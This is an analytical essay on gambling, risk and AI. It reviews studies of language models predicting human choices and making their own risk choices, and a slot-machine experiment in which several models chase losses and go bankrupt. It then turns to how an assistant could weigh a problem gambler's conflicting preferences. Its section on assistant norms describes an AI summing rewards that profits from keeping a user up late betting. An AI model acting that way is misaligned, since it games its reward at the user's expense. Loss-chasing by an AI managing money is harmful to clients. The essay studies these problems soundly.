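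To test Centaur, they held back a tenth of the participants. Each model's score was the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the person's actual choice, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and a collection of specialised psychological models 0.56. These scores correspond to a typical (geometric mean) probability for the actual choice of about 64% for Centaur and 57% for the specialised models. The collection included models of learning as well as prospect theory, so 0.56 is not prospect theory's own score. Centaur did better than the specialised model in all but one of the experiments compared.

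Binz and colleagues also found that Centaur improved on Llama in experiments outside its training data, including a familiar task with a new cover story and a set of logic problems. Critics suspected that Centaur took a shortcut by relying on patterns in each person's earlier choices. For example, someone who has pressed the left button ten times will probably press it again, and a model can predict this without other information about the task. Two groups reported that Centaur kept most of its accuracy when they removed the instructions or left only the person's earlier choices.

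Oh and Gobet checked this on fourteen smaller models they had trained on the same data. When they hid what participants had seen and the feedback they had received, the models lost 76% of what they had gained from training and did worse than chance, so earlier choices alone can't explain the accuracy. But the models were much weaker on new material. Models about a hundredth of Centaur's size could match it on Psych-101, yet on 18 new experiments only three of the fourteen beat the study's best ordinary language model, which had no special training on human choices. Centaur's predictions are probably reliable for the kinds of experiment it was trained on, but those are very different from gambling one's own savings in a casino.

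### What a good prediction leaves out

Consider again the man who takes 80% of the bets on red that come his way. If nothing else distinguishes the occasions, the best possible predictor gives each bet a probability of 80%, and its average score is

−(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) ≈ 0.50

A model that predicts a gambler's bets gets the same score whether he enjoys the game, misjudges the odds or bets compulsively. Data on how he responds to fees and smaller stakes would help distinguish these explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies even to a perfect predictor, so we would still need assumptions about how his preferences lead to his bets.

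*Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) describes a language model trained only on made-up sums, such as 0.5 × 100 = 50, with no data on people's preferences. The researchers then used the model's internal representations to predict people's choices between gambles. The predictions were best when the probabilities and amounts in the sums appeared about as often as they do in real life.

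Psychologists disagree about whether Centaur explains anything. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that Centaur's creators treat its match with human behaviour as a sign that its workings resemble human cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, and argues that the same method would fit almost any data with some statistical regularity, human or not. Oh and Gobet suggest using it more modestly, to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable. If prospect theory predicts much less than that in some experiment, psychologists know there is something left to explain.

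### Predictions that people will follow the averages

Ordinary language models tend to predict that people will choose more rationally than they do. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked five models from 2024 to predict people's choices in Peterson's data. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always choosing the gamble with the higher expected value. For people's actual choices, the correlation was only 0.48. Without the reasoning, the models' predictions were noisy, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. When the researchers asked GPT-4o what monkeys would choose, its answers were closer to people's actual choices.

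Liu and colleagues also gave the models the reverse problem of inferring what someone likes from what they choose. GPT-4o's answers correlated at 0.97 with those of human judges, because people also interpret each other's choices as more rational than they are. If an assistant concludes that a man who buys lottery tickets every week must get a lot out of them, it could be wrong even if many people agreed with it.

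Several newer studies instead test which gambles the models themselves choose. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave the same choices to 20 models and 360 people. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 chose almost exactly as a maximiser of expected money would, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. The correlation for people was 0.14, partly because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. No leading model's choices had a correlation above 0.42 with people's. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggested that reasoning models come so close to maximising expected money because they were trained in mathematical reasoning.

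Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, directly tested how well language models predict people, using a new collection of experiments with 208,000 participants. They compared models that had only learned from text with versions that developers had trained further to be useful assistants. The further training consistently made the models worse at predicting people, and the gap was wider in newer models, though still small. But Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models answered more like people in tasks about preferences, and more rationally in tasks about beliefs. So it is unclear whether newer models are generally becoming less like people, but an assistant that reasons step by step seems a poor guide to how people gamble.

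### Current models and risk

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, tested nine models on choices between a sure sum and an even-chance gamble. In one set, the gamble was worth 10 tokens on average and the sure sum rose in steps of one token. GPT-5.6 Sol switched from the gamble to the sure sum at about 9.5 tokens, which counts as risk-neutral given the size of the steps. It did the same whether the tokens were for itself, another AI system or a person.

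Other models were more cautious when choosing for a person than for themselves. Claude Opus 5 switched at 9.1 tokens for itself and 8.0 for a person, and Kimi K3 at 9.6 and 7.8. Opus 5 was less consistent than the other leading models when the researchers repeated or reworded the question.

The amount of money mattered too. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when the gamble was worth $10 on average, but at $10 million it would accept about 8% less than the expected value to avoid the risk. For Claude Sonnet 5, this discount rose from 10% to 24%. These were all one-off choices, so they don't show what a model does after a run of losses.

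### Six models at a slot machine

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which six language models played a simulated slot machine. Each game started with $100, and the model could stop at any time. A bet won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake, so the average loss was 10% of the stake. Each model played 1,600 games in which every bet was $10 and 1,600 in which it chose its own stake, from $5 to $100. The researchers also varied the prompt, for example by stating the odds or asking the model to set a target.

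| Model | Bankrupt with fixed bets | Bankrupt with free bets | Average rounds, fixed | Average rounds, free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21% | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6% | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48% | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 21% | 5.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72% | 9.0 | 28.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5% | 3.8 | 7.7 |

This comparison favours the fixed bets, because nobody can lose $100 in fewer than ten bets of $10. Lee and colleagues therefore ran another test in which three of the models either had to stake a set amount every round or could stake any amount up to it. The models still went bankrupt more often when they could choose, by 7 to 45 percentage points depending on the set amount. They made many moderate bets instead of a few large ones. As with the motorcycle buyer who bets $10 at a time, playing for longer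 meant that the house edge applied to more bets.

A further experiment on Llama 3.1 8B separated the freedom to choose a stake from the freedom to change it:

- With a compulsory stake of $70, it went bankrupt in 2% of games.
- When it picked a stake of up to $70 once and had to keep it, the rate was 5%.
- When it could pick again every round, the rate was 85%.
- Raising the maximum to $100 made little difference, at 80%.

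The model usually stopped after its first loss when the stake was fixed, but played about 16 rounds when it could change the stake. Lee and colleagues conclude that variable stakes lead to ruin because they let the model choose a new stake after a loss, which is when loss chasing happens. In a similar comparison on Llama and Gemma, the models often declined to bet when the stake was fixed, so part of the difference between fixed and variable stakes there came from whether the models started playing.

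Their main measure of chasing, the rise in the share of her money that a player bets after a loss, can increase even when the bet stays the same. If a player with $100 loses $10 and bets $10 again, her stake rises from 10% of her money to 11%. With fixed bets, this effect raised the share by about 10% after a single loss. With free bets, the share rose by 58%, but the effect is also larger when stakes are larger. A player who loses half of her money and then bets the same amount again doubles the share, and in the average game with free bets, about a fifth of the bets were at least half of the balance. The 58% is also an average that counts every fall in the share as zero. It therefore doesn't show how far the models raised their bets in dollars after losing.

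### Targets that move

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of goals in a separate investment game. Each round, a model could leave with its money or choose one of three gambles that lost money on average, ranging from an even chance of a small gain to a small chance of a large one. Asking the model to set its own target roughly doubled bankruptcies, from about 19% to 36% of games. Telling it to maximise its reward had no such effect. The increase was large in the four commercial models but small or absent in Llama and Gemma.

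A target can make risk-taking reasonable, as it did for the motorcycle buyer, and a model told to aim for a particular sum has a similar reason to prefer long odds. But having a target doesn't explain why the models often raised it during play. When Lee and colleagues counted only targets the models stated outright, the models raised them in 25 to 37% of games with the goal prompt and almost never without it.

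### Similar behaviour, different causes

Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" only to describe a pattern of behaviour, and do not claim that the models feel craving or suffer. The models they tested were small or old by 2026 standards, and they leave tests of frontier-scale models to future work.

The same pattern could have several causes. The prompt listed every past result and could include a line such as "Currently 4 consecutive losses", which may have led the model to respond to the streak. A language model may also continue a gambling story the way such stories usually go. Lee and colleagues tested one kind of imitation by adding an example game in which the player raised the stakes. This increased bankruptcies in only one of six comparisons, so the models weren't just copying the prompt, but they could still have been repeating patterns from their training data.

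The researchers also looked inside Llama and Gemma. They calculated how the models' internal states differed between unusually bold and unusually cautious bets. The models staked more when the researchers added this difference during play, and less when they removed it. This is good evidence that the internal state they changed affects the bets. But they had derived it from the bets themselves, so the result explains little about why a model bets boldly, and is no evidence about whether people do so for the same reason. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) makes the general point that agreement between human and model choices is not enough to show that they share a mechanism.

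### Standing in for gamblers and managing their money

A regulator might want to test a new betting limit on simulated customers. A reasoning model that follows expected value might simulate people who never gamble, while Llama 3.1 8B might simulate people who nearly always go broke. The regulator couldn't use either to estimate how many real customers the limit would help. Describing each customer to the model may not solve this problem. Binz and colleagues (2026) gave models details of individual participants, including clinical diagnoses where available, and this hardly improved the models' predictions of what each person did. The regulator could still use simulations to find ideas to test on real gamblers.

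An agent that manages someone's money can choose badly without showing any sign of addiction. Suppose a client has $10,000, her utility is the square root of her wealth, and her agent must choose between a sure gain of $9,500 and an even chance of gaining $20,000 or nothing. An agent that maximises expected money takes the gamble, which is worth $10,000 on average. To the client, the gamble is worth the same as a sure gain of $8,660, so the agent's choice costs her the equivalent of $840. An agent that is more cautious for people in general may do better, but its level of caution may not match hers.

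She could try the agent with a small sum first, but Mikaelson and colleagues' results suggest that it may treat a larger sum differently. She could also fix its stakes in advance so that it can't change them after a loss. Llama's results support that precaution, though they come from one small model. The wording of her instructions may also matter. In Lee and colleagues' slot-machine game, telling models to maximise their final balance did not narrow the gap in bankruptcies between free and fixed betting, but telling them explicitly to maximise expected value did.

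## Which of a gambler's preferences should count

A client may give different instructions at different times of day, however carefully she words them. Martin, for example, bets on football on his phone. At breakfast he sets a limit of $50 for the day. By midnight he has lost it all, so he asks an AI assistant for tips on a late match and stakes another $100. He regrets it the next day, and this happens most weeks. Helen, by contrast, stakes $40 every Saturday. She knows that this costs her about $4 a week on average, and she is happy with the habit.

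Helen's choices, plans, considered opinion and enjoyment all agree, so it hardly matters which of them we use to decide what she wants. In Martin's case they conflict, and whoever designs the assistant has to decide which of them it should follow.

### Five standards

The simplest policy is to give Martin what he asks for at midnight. He is an adult, the money is his, and by then he knows things he didn't know at breakfast, such as how much he is enjoying the evening. Nobody else has to judge what is good for him. But his answer depends on when he is asked. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which workers chose a snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier, whatever time of day the snack would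 arrive. Being hungry today is a poor reason to want a chocolate bar next week. Similarly, Martin would probably set a higher limit for next week if the assistant asked him at midnight, so a firm that controls when he is asked can influence his answer.

Holding Martin to his earlier plan avoids this problem. He set the limit when he was calm, for exactly the situation he is now in. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest giving more weight to decisions that people make after longer deliberation, which would favour the limit if Martin thought about it for longer than he thought about the bet. But people also make bad plans. A man who resolves never to eat dessert again isn't obviously wiser when he makes the resolution than when he breaks it at a wedding. Heimer and colleagues used players' plans to measure their welfare, but had only weak evidence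 for doing so.

A third standard is informed choice, meaning what Martin would choose if he knew the odds and his own record. This works well when a bet depends on a false belief. Infante and colleagues accept that people who overpay for electricity because the tariffs are confusing are making a mistake, since everyone would rather pay less for the same electricity. A bettor who accepts worse odds than he could get on the same match is making much the same mistake. But the standard changes nothing if Martin already knows he will probably lose. It also fails if gambling has changed what he cares about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that preferences can adapt to an addictive environment, and that the new preferences are no more informed than the old ones.

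We could instead ask which of his desires Martin endorses when he reflects on them. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting something from wanting to have that want, which he called a second-order desire. He described one addict who hates his addiction and struggles against it, and another who is glad of it and would try to revive it if it weakened. Martin resembles the first addict. Helen isn't addicted, but she endorses her habit as the second one does. This standard explains why failed attempts to stop seem so important. However, a second-order desire can also be misguided. A man who grew up believing that card games are sinful may wish he didn't enjoy a harmless weekly game of bridge, and it is doubtful that an assistant should help him give it up.

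Martin's regret may only reflect the fact that he lost, rather than what he endorses. If he stakes his $100 at roughly even odds, he will win almost half the time, and we would learn more by asking him on the mornings after those wins too. If he regrets betting even when he has won, he objects to the betting itself, but if he regrets it only after losing, he may just wish that he had won.

The last standard is how the betting makes Martin feel, both at the time and the next day. Suppose it raises his mood by 4 points for two hours, then lowers it by 1 point for the 16 hours he is awake the next day. The total is 8 − 16, or −8, so by this standard the betting is bad for him even though he enjoys it. This approach doesn't require us to choose between his preferences at breakfast and at midnight, but it does require reliable measurements of mood. Infante and colleagues note that people's judgements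 of how satisfied they are depend on what they happen to be thinking about. The economist Douglas Bernheim also sees serious conceptual difficulties in measuring well-being directly. And a pill that removed Martin's regret would raise the total to +8 without restoring his savings, which he may care about as well as his mood.

### Using only the choices that agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a way to judge welfare from choices even when some of them conflict. They say a person *unambiguously chooses* x over y (written xP\*y) if she never chooses y when x is available. This must hold in every situation we count as relevant, whatever the time of day or the wording of the question.

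Say Martin has three options: stop, bet $100 at the best odds on offer, or make the same bet at worse odds.

| When he chooses | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakfast | Stop | Bet at the best odds | Bet at worse odds |
| Midnight | Bet at the best odds | Bet at worse odds | Stop |

The gambler never takes worse odds when he can have the best ones, so he unambiguously chooses the best odds. But at breakfast he chooses to stop gambling and at midnight he chooses to bet, so neither is unambiguously better. An assistant using this method should find him good odds if he bets, but the method doesn't settle whether it should help him bet. Bernheim and Rangel prove that, under weak assumptions, unambiguous choices never form a cycle, so any finite set of options includes at least one that no other option is unambiguously chosen over.

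Someone might defend Martin's consistency by saying that "a bet that I choose at midnight" and "a bet that I choose at breakfast" are different options, so he never changes his mind. Bernheim and Rangel have a good reply. If someone else decides for him, neither option is available, only a bet that someone else chooses, so his past choices would be no guide to what he wants. A car's colour, by contrast, stays the same whoever chooses it, so we can sensibly treat a red car and a green car as different options.

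We can get a firmer answer by excluding some choices. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of choices made in situations that confuse or manipulate the person. If Martin bet because a notification falsely told him that he was due a win, we would have a reason to exclude that bet. Stopping comes out best if we exclude all his midnight choices, and betting does if we exclude his breakfast choices. Some people would favour breakfast because he is then far enough from the temptation to resist it, while others would favour midnight because he can appreciate the reward properly only in the moment. Bernheim and Rangel say that we cannot settle this from the choices alone. Their theory of cue-triggered mistakes could give us a reason to exclude the midnight bets, but only if we had independent evidence that a cue had triggered them.

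The method is cautious, which is reassuring when someone wants to overrule a gambler for his own good. But it helps a regulator much less, because people with the most serious gambling problems often make conflicting choices.

### Whether there is a true preference underneath

Many behavioural economists try to work out what people would choose if they made no mistakes. Infante and colleagues call this *preference purification*. They quote Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's description of bad decisions as ones that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues argue that this treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Nobody explains how the inner agent thinks, so we have no way to find out what it wants.

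They illustrate the problem with an experiment on coffee mugs. Students who already owned a mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, but students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at only $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but it is hard to say which value is the mistake. The same could happen with betting limits. Suppose Martin would enter $50 if an app left the box blank, but would choose $150 if the app suggested $200. Neither figure is clearly his true limit. Appealing to "complete self-control" doesn't help, because it assumes that the breakfast plan is the one that should count.

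*The econ within or the econ above* defends preference purification without an inner agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality from structural rationality, which is usually understood as how well a person's attitudes fit together. If Martin also wants to save for a flat and to stop lying to his wife, his wish for betting tips fits worst with the rest. This seems a reasonable ground for favouring the limit. But we couldn't use it to work out what the mug is worth, or to decide between the preferences of a gambler whose other aims are evenly divided.

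Robert Sugden, one of the critics, would rather stop looking for true preferences. Collins explains in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage* that Sugden wants to replace the utilitarian basis of economics with a contractarian one, which looks for arrangements that people could agree to.

### When more use means less value

Online platforms usually have less information than an assistant that knows about Martin's limit. They see what people click on and how long they stay, and often take longer use as a sign that people like what they get. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this inference can be mistaken even if the people running a platform only want to make its users happy.

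In their model, a person looks at a series of items, such as videos. Each has an average value of v to him, and takes time that he could have spent on something worth W. After each item there is a probability q that he is still interested. Once he loses interest he would like to leave, but each item has a probability p of drawing him straight into the next one before he can decide. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's *moreishness*, as with potato chips. The average number of items he looks at is

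1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and their net value to him is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the time when he is interested, and the second covers the time when he would rather have left. If the net value would be negative, he foresees this and stays away altogether. Let v be 1.5, W be 1 and q be 0.9:

| Moreishness (p) | Average items per visit | Net value of a visit |
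| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10 | 5 |
| 50% | 11 | 4 |
| 80% | 14 | 1 |
| 83.3% | 15 | 0 |
| 90% | 0 (he stays away) | 0 |

A platform that tries different content and keeps whatever makes visits longest will settle on 83.3%, where a visit is worth nothing to him. If it goes further, he suddenly quits, though he had been using it more than ever.

A longer visit can also be better for him. If p stays at 0 and better content raises q to about 0.933, he again looks at 15 items on average, but the visit is now worth 7.5. A platform that sees only the 15 items can't tell the two cases apart. In other cases, content becomes more valuable as it becomes more moreish. If v is 1.5 + 0.4p, the best value for p is 50%, where he looks at 11 items worth a total of 6. Visits are longest when p is about 90%, where he looks at nearly 19 items and their total value is again zero.

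To apply the model to a betting app, we can treat each bet as an item and include its average loss in W. Martin could then be betting out of interest until he has lost $50 and out of moreishness after that. But the model probably makes betting look too harmless. It assumes that the user foresees his own lapses, while a naive gambler might keep coming back even when a visit does him more harm than good. Kleinberg and colleagues also leave out how past use changes what a person wants, which is central to models of addiction.

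### How betting firms use their data

A betting firm earns money when its customers lose, so it has a direct reason to increase play. *Sensible sports betting* (Sasaki, Cohen and Rose-Berman, 2026) cites a 2024 Wall Street Journal review which found that 0.5% of customers at a major American sportsbook generated more than 70% of its revenue. Not all of these customers have a gambling problem, but a program that chose offers to maximise revenue would learn mainly from a few people who lose a great deal.

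According to Sasaki and colleagues, gambling firms are adding AI throughout their platforms and using data on customers' behaviour to find the moments when people are most likely to keep betting, such as after a loss or late at night. Sasaki and colleagues consider it plausible that targeting people at these moments worsens the harm, but their evidence is indirect. It includes research on loss chasing and a review suggesting that people with gambling problems are more likely to belong to loyalty schemes. Heavy gamblers would tend to join these schemes anyway, so the review's finding doesn't show that the schemes' offers cause harm.

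The same data could help to detect harm, since they record sudden large deposits, chasing and unusually long sessions. *Multimodal Generative AI and Foundation Models for Behavioural Health in Online Gambling* (2025) cites several studies that apply machine learning to this problem, including one on at-risk online gamblers in France. Even a good detector would raise many false alarms. Suppose 2% of 10,000 customers have a serious problem, and the detector flags 80% of them along with 10% of everyone else. It would flag 160 people with a problem and 980 without one. A firm could reasonably stop sending bonuses to all 1,140, but closing their accounts would mostly affect people like Helen. Even an accurate detector isn't a safeguard in itself, because a firm could also use it to decide who should get a bonus after a loss.

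Regulators have begun to restrict these uses. Coyne (2026), in *American Moneyline*, reports that the Netherlands has banned using algorithms to profile and target vulnerable players. In the United States, the SAFE Bet Act would stop sportsbooks from using AI to track people's betting and tailor offers to them, and a New York bill would ban notifications prompting people to bet or deposit money. Both were still proposals in January 2026, when Sasaki and colleagues described them.

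Other rules deal with the design of the games. In 2021 Britain banned automatic play and spins faster than 2.5 seconds on online slots. It also stopped firms from letting customers cancel a withdrawal to carry on gambling. A customer who cancels a withdrawal has chosen first to keep his money and then to risk it, and the regulator in effect gave priority to the earlier choice.

Optional tools seem to help less. Coyne cites an Australian firm where only 0.8% of 200,000 customers had set a deposit limit. She concludes that governments should restrict the most addictive features for everyone. She answers the objection that this limits people's freedom by saying that the freedom to bet 200 times an hour on table tennis at 3 a.m. is no freedom at all, because the sites are designed to distort people's choices. This argument is too broad, since supermarkets also arrange their shelves to influence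 shoppers. Coyne accepts that restrictions would affect recreational gamblers too. But a limit on very fast or late-night betting would hardly affect Helen, so it is easier to justify than a ban on betting.

### Whether rationality requires a utility function

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to making preferences the target for AI systems at all. They argue partly that expected utility describes people badly, because people make systematic errors and sometimes can't compare their options. Someone who must choose between poverty in a democracy and security without political freedom may be unable to say that either is better, or that they are equally good. People also construct preferences from reasons and values. If an assistant knows that Martin prefers betting to staying in but doesn't know why, it can't reliably predict what he would think of a new kind of game.

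They also deny that a rational person must have complete preferences. The usual argument for completeness is a money pump. Suppose Martin can't rank an evening with his friends against an evening with his sister, even if one of them costs him an extra $10. He has arranged to see his friends, and a trader offers to swap this for an evening with his sister. He has no preference against the swap, so he accepts. The trader then offers to swap back for $10. Martin has no preference against that either, so he accepts again and ends up with his original plan and $10 less.

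Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that Martin can avoid the loss by never accepting something worse than an option he has already turned down. He could have kept the evening with his friends for free, so he refuses to pay $10 for it now. Philosophers dispute this reply. The rule makes his decision depend on an option that is no longer open, and Johan Gustafsson, who defends the money-pump argument, holds that such options shouldn't matter. But someone with incomplete preferences can avoid a sure loss by following the rule. It doesn't help with the midnight bets, because there Martin has a clear preference at breakfast and the opposite one at midnight.

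Even if everyone had to maximise expected utility, the theory would not determine which preferences are worth having. Martin could use it to work out how to pursue the aims he has at breakfast or the ones he has at midnight, but not to decide which to pursue.

### Norms for an assistant

One possible solution is to give the assistant a different reward function for each context, so that it serves Martin's breakfast aims at breakfast and his midnight aims at midnight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if the assistant adds up its rewards over time, it has an incentive to bring about the contexts in which rewards are easiest to get. For example, if it scores one point for each request it fulfils, and Martin makes two requests at breakfast and twenty on a night when he is betting, it would score more by keeping him up late.

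Their alternative is to design an AI system around norms for its role. A good assistant, in their account, doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, and it leaves hard choices to him while helping him make them well. It can also put his values ahead of what he asks for at the moment. At midnight, such an assistant might remind Martin of his limit and tell him that its tips are unlikely to beat the sportsbook's margin. If he had asked it at breakfast not to help him bet more than $50, it would have a good reason to refuse until the next day. If Helen asked for help, it could simply compare the odds for her.

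The assistant must still know which of Martin's wishes express his values, which was the original question. The norms are also open to dispute, since a betting firm would write very different ones for its chatbot than Martin's wife would. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to agree on the norms, much as Sugden wants them to agree on economic arrangements.

People can sometimes agree on a rule without settling what Martin really wants. Sasaki and colleagues report research showing that betting limits work best when reductions take effect at once and increases take effect only after a delay. With a one-day delay, Martin could not raise his limit at midnight and use it the same night, but he could bet more if he still wanted to a day later. Helen might occasionally have to wait a day to place a larger bet. Both could reasonably accept this rule, though it wouldn't stop Martin from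 opening an account with another firm.

### Utility as an approximation

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to keep utility functions in some settings. A utility function is compact, whereas a list of all of a person's preferences would be enormous and would be little help in predicting a new choice. They think people are usually willing to trade off their values in narrow contexts such as buying groceries or planning a trip. A program that learns those trade-offs and does nothing else can be useful even if its model of the person is incomplete.

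Bernheim and Rangel support this more formally by showing that when choices depart only slightly from the standard axioms, ignoring the departures gives approximately the right measure of welfare. For example, if someone picks a slightly more expensive brand when the shop puts it at eye level, that choice is not a serious problem for a shopping program.

Respecting the customer's values is good advice, but it doesn't determine how long a delay should last or how heavily to tax parlays. To decide that, somebody has to compare how much Martin gains with how much Helen loses. Brown and colleagues could estimate a tax on sports betting only because they used a model of what bettors gain and lose.

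The approximation is reasonable as long as a function that fits a person's choices in one setting also fits their choices in others. We can check this by estimating the function from choices made at breakfast and using it to predict choices made at midnight. It would probably predict Helen's midnight choices well, but it would fail badly for Martin. A program that detected this failure would have a reason to ask him about it at breakfast, before the next match.
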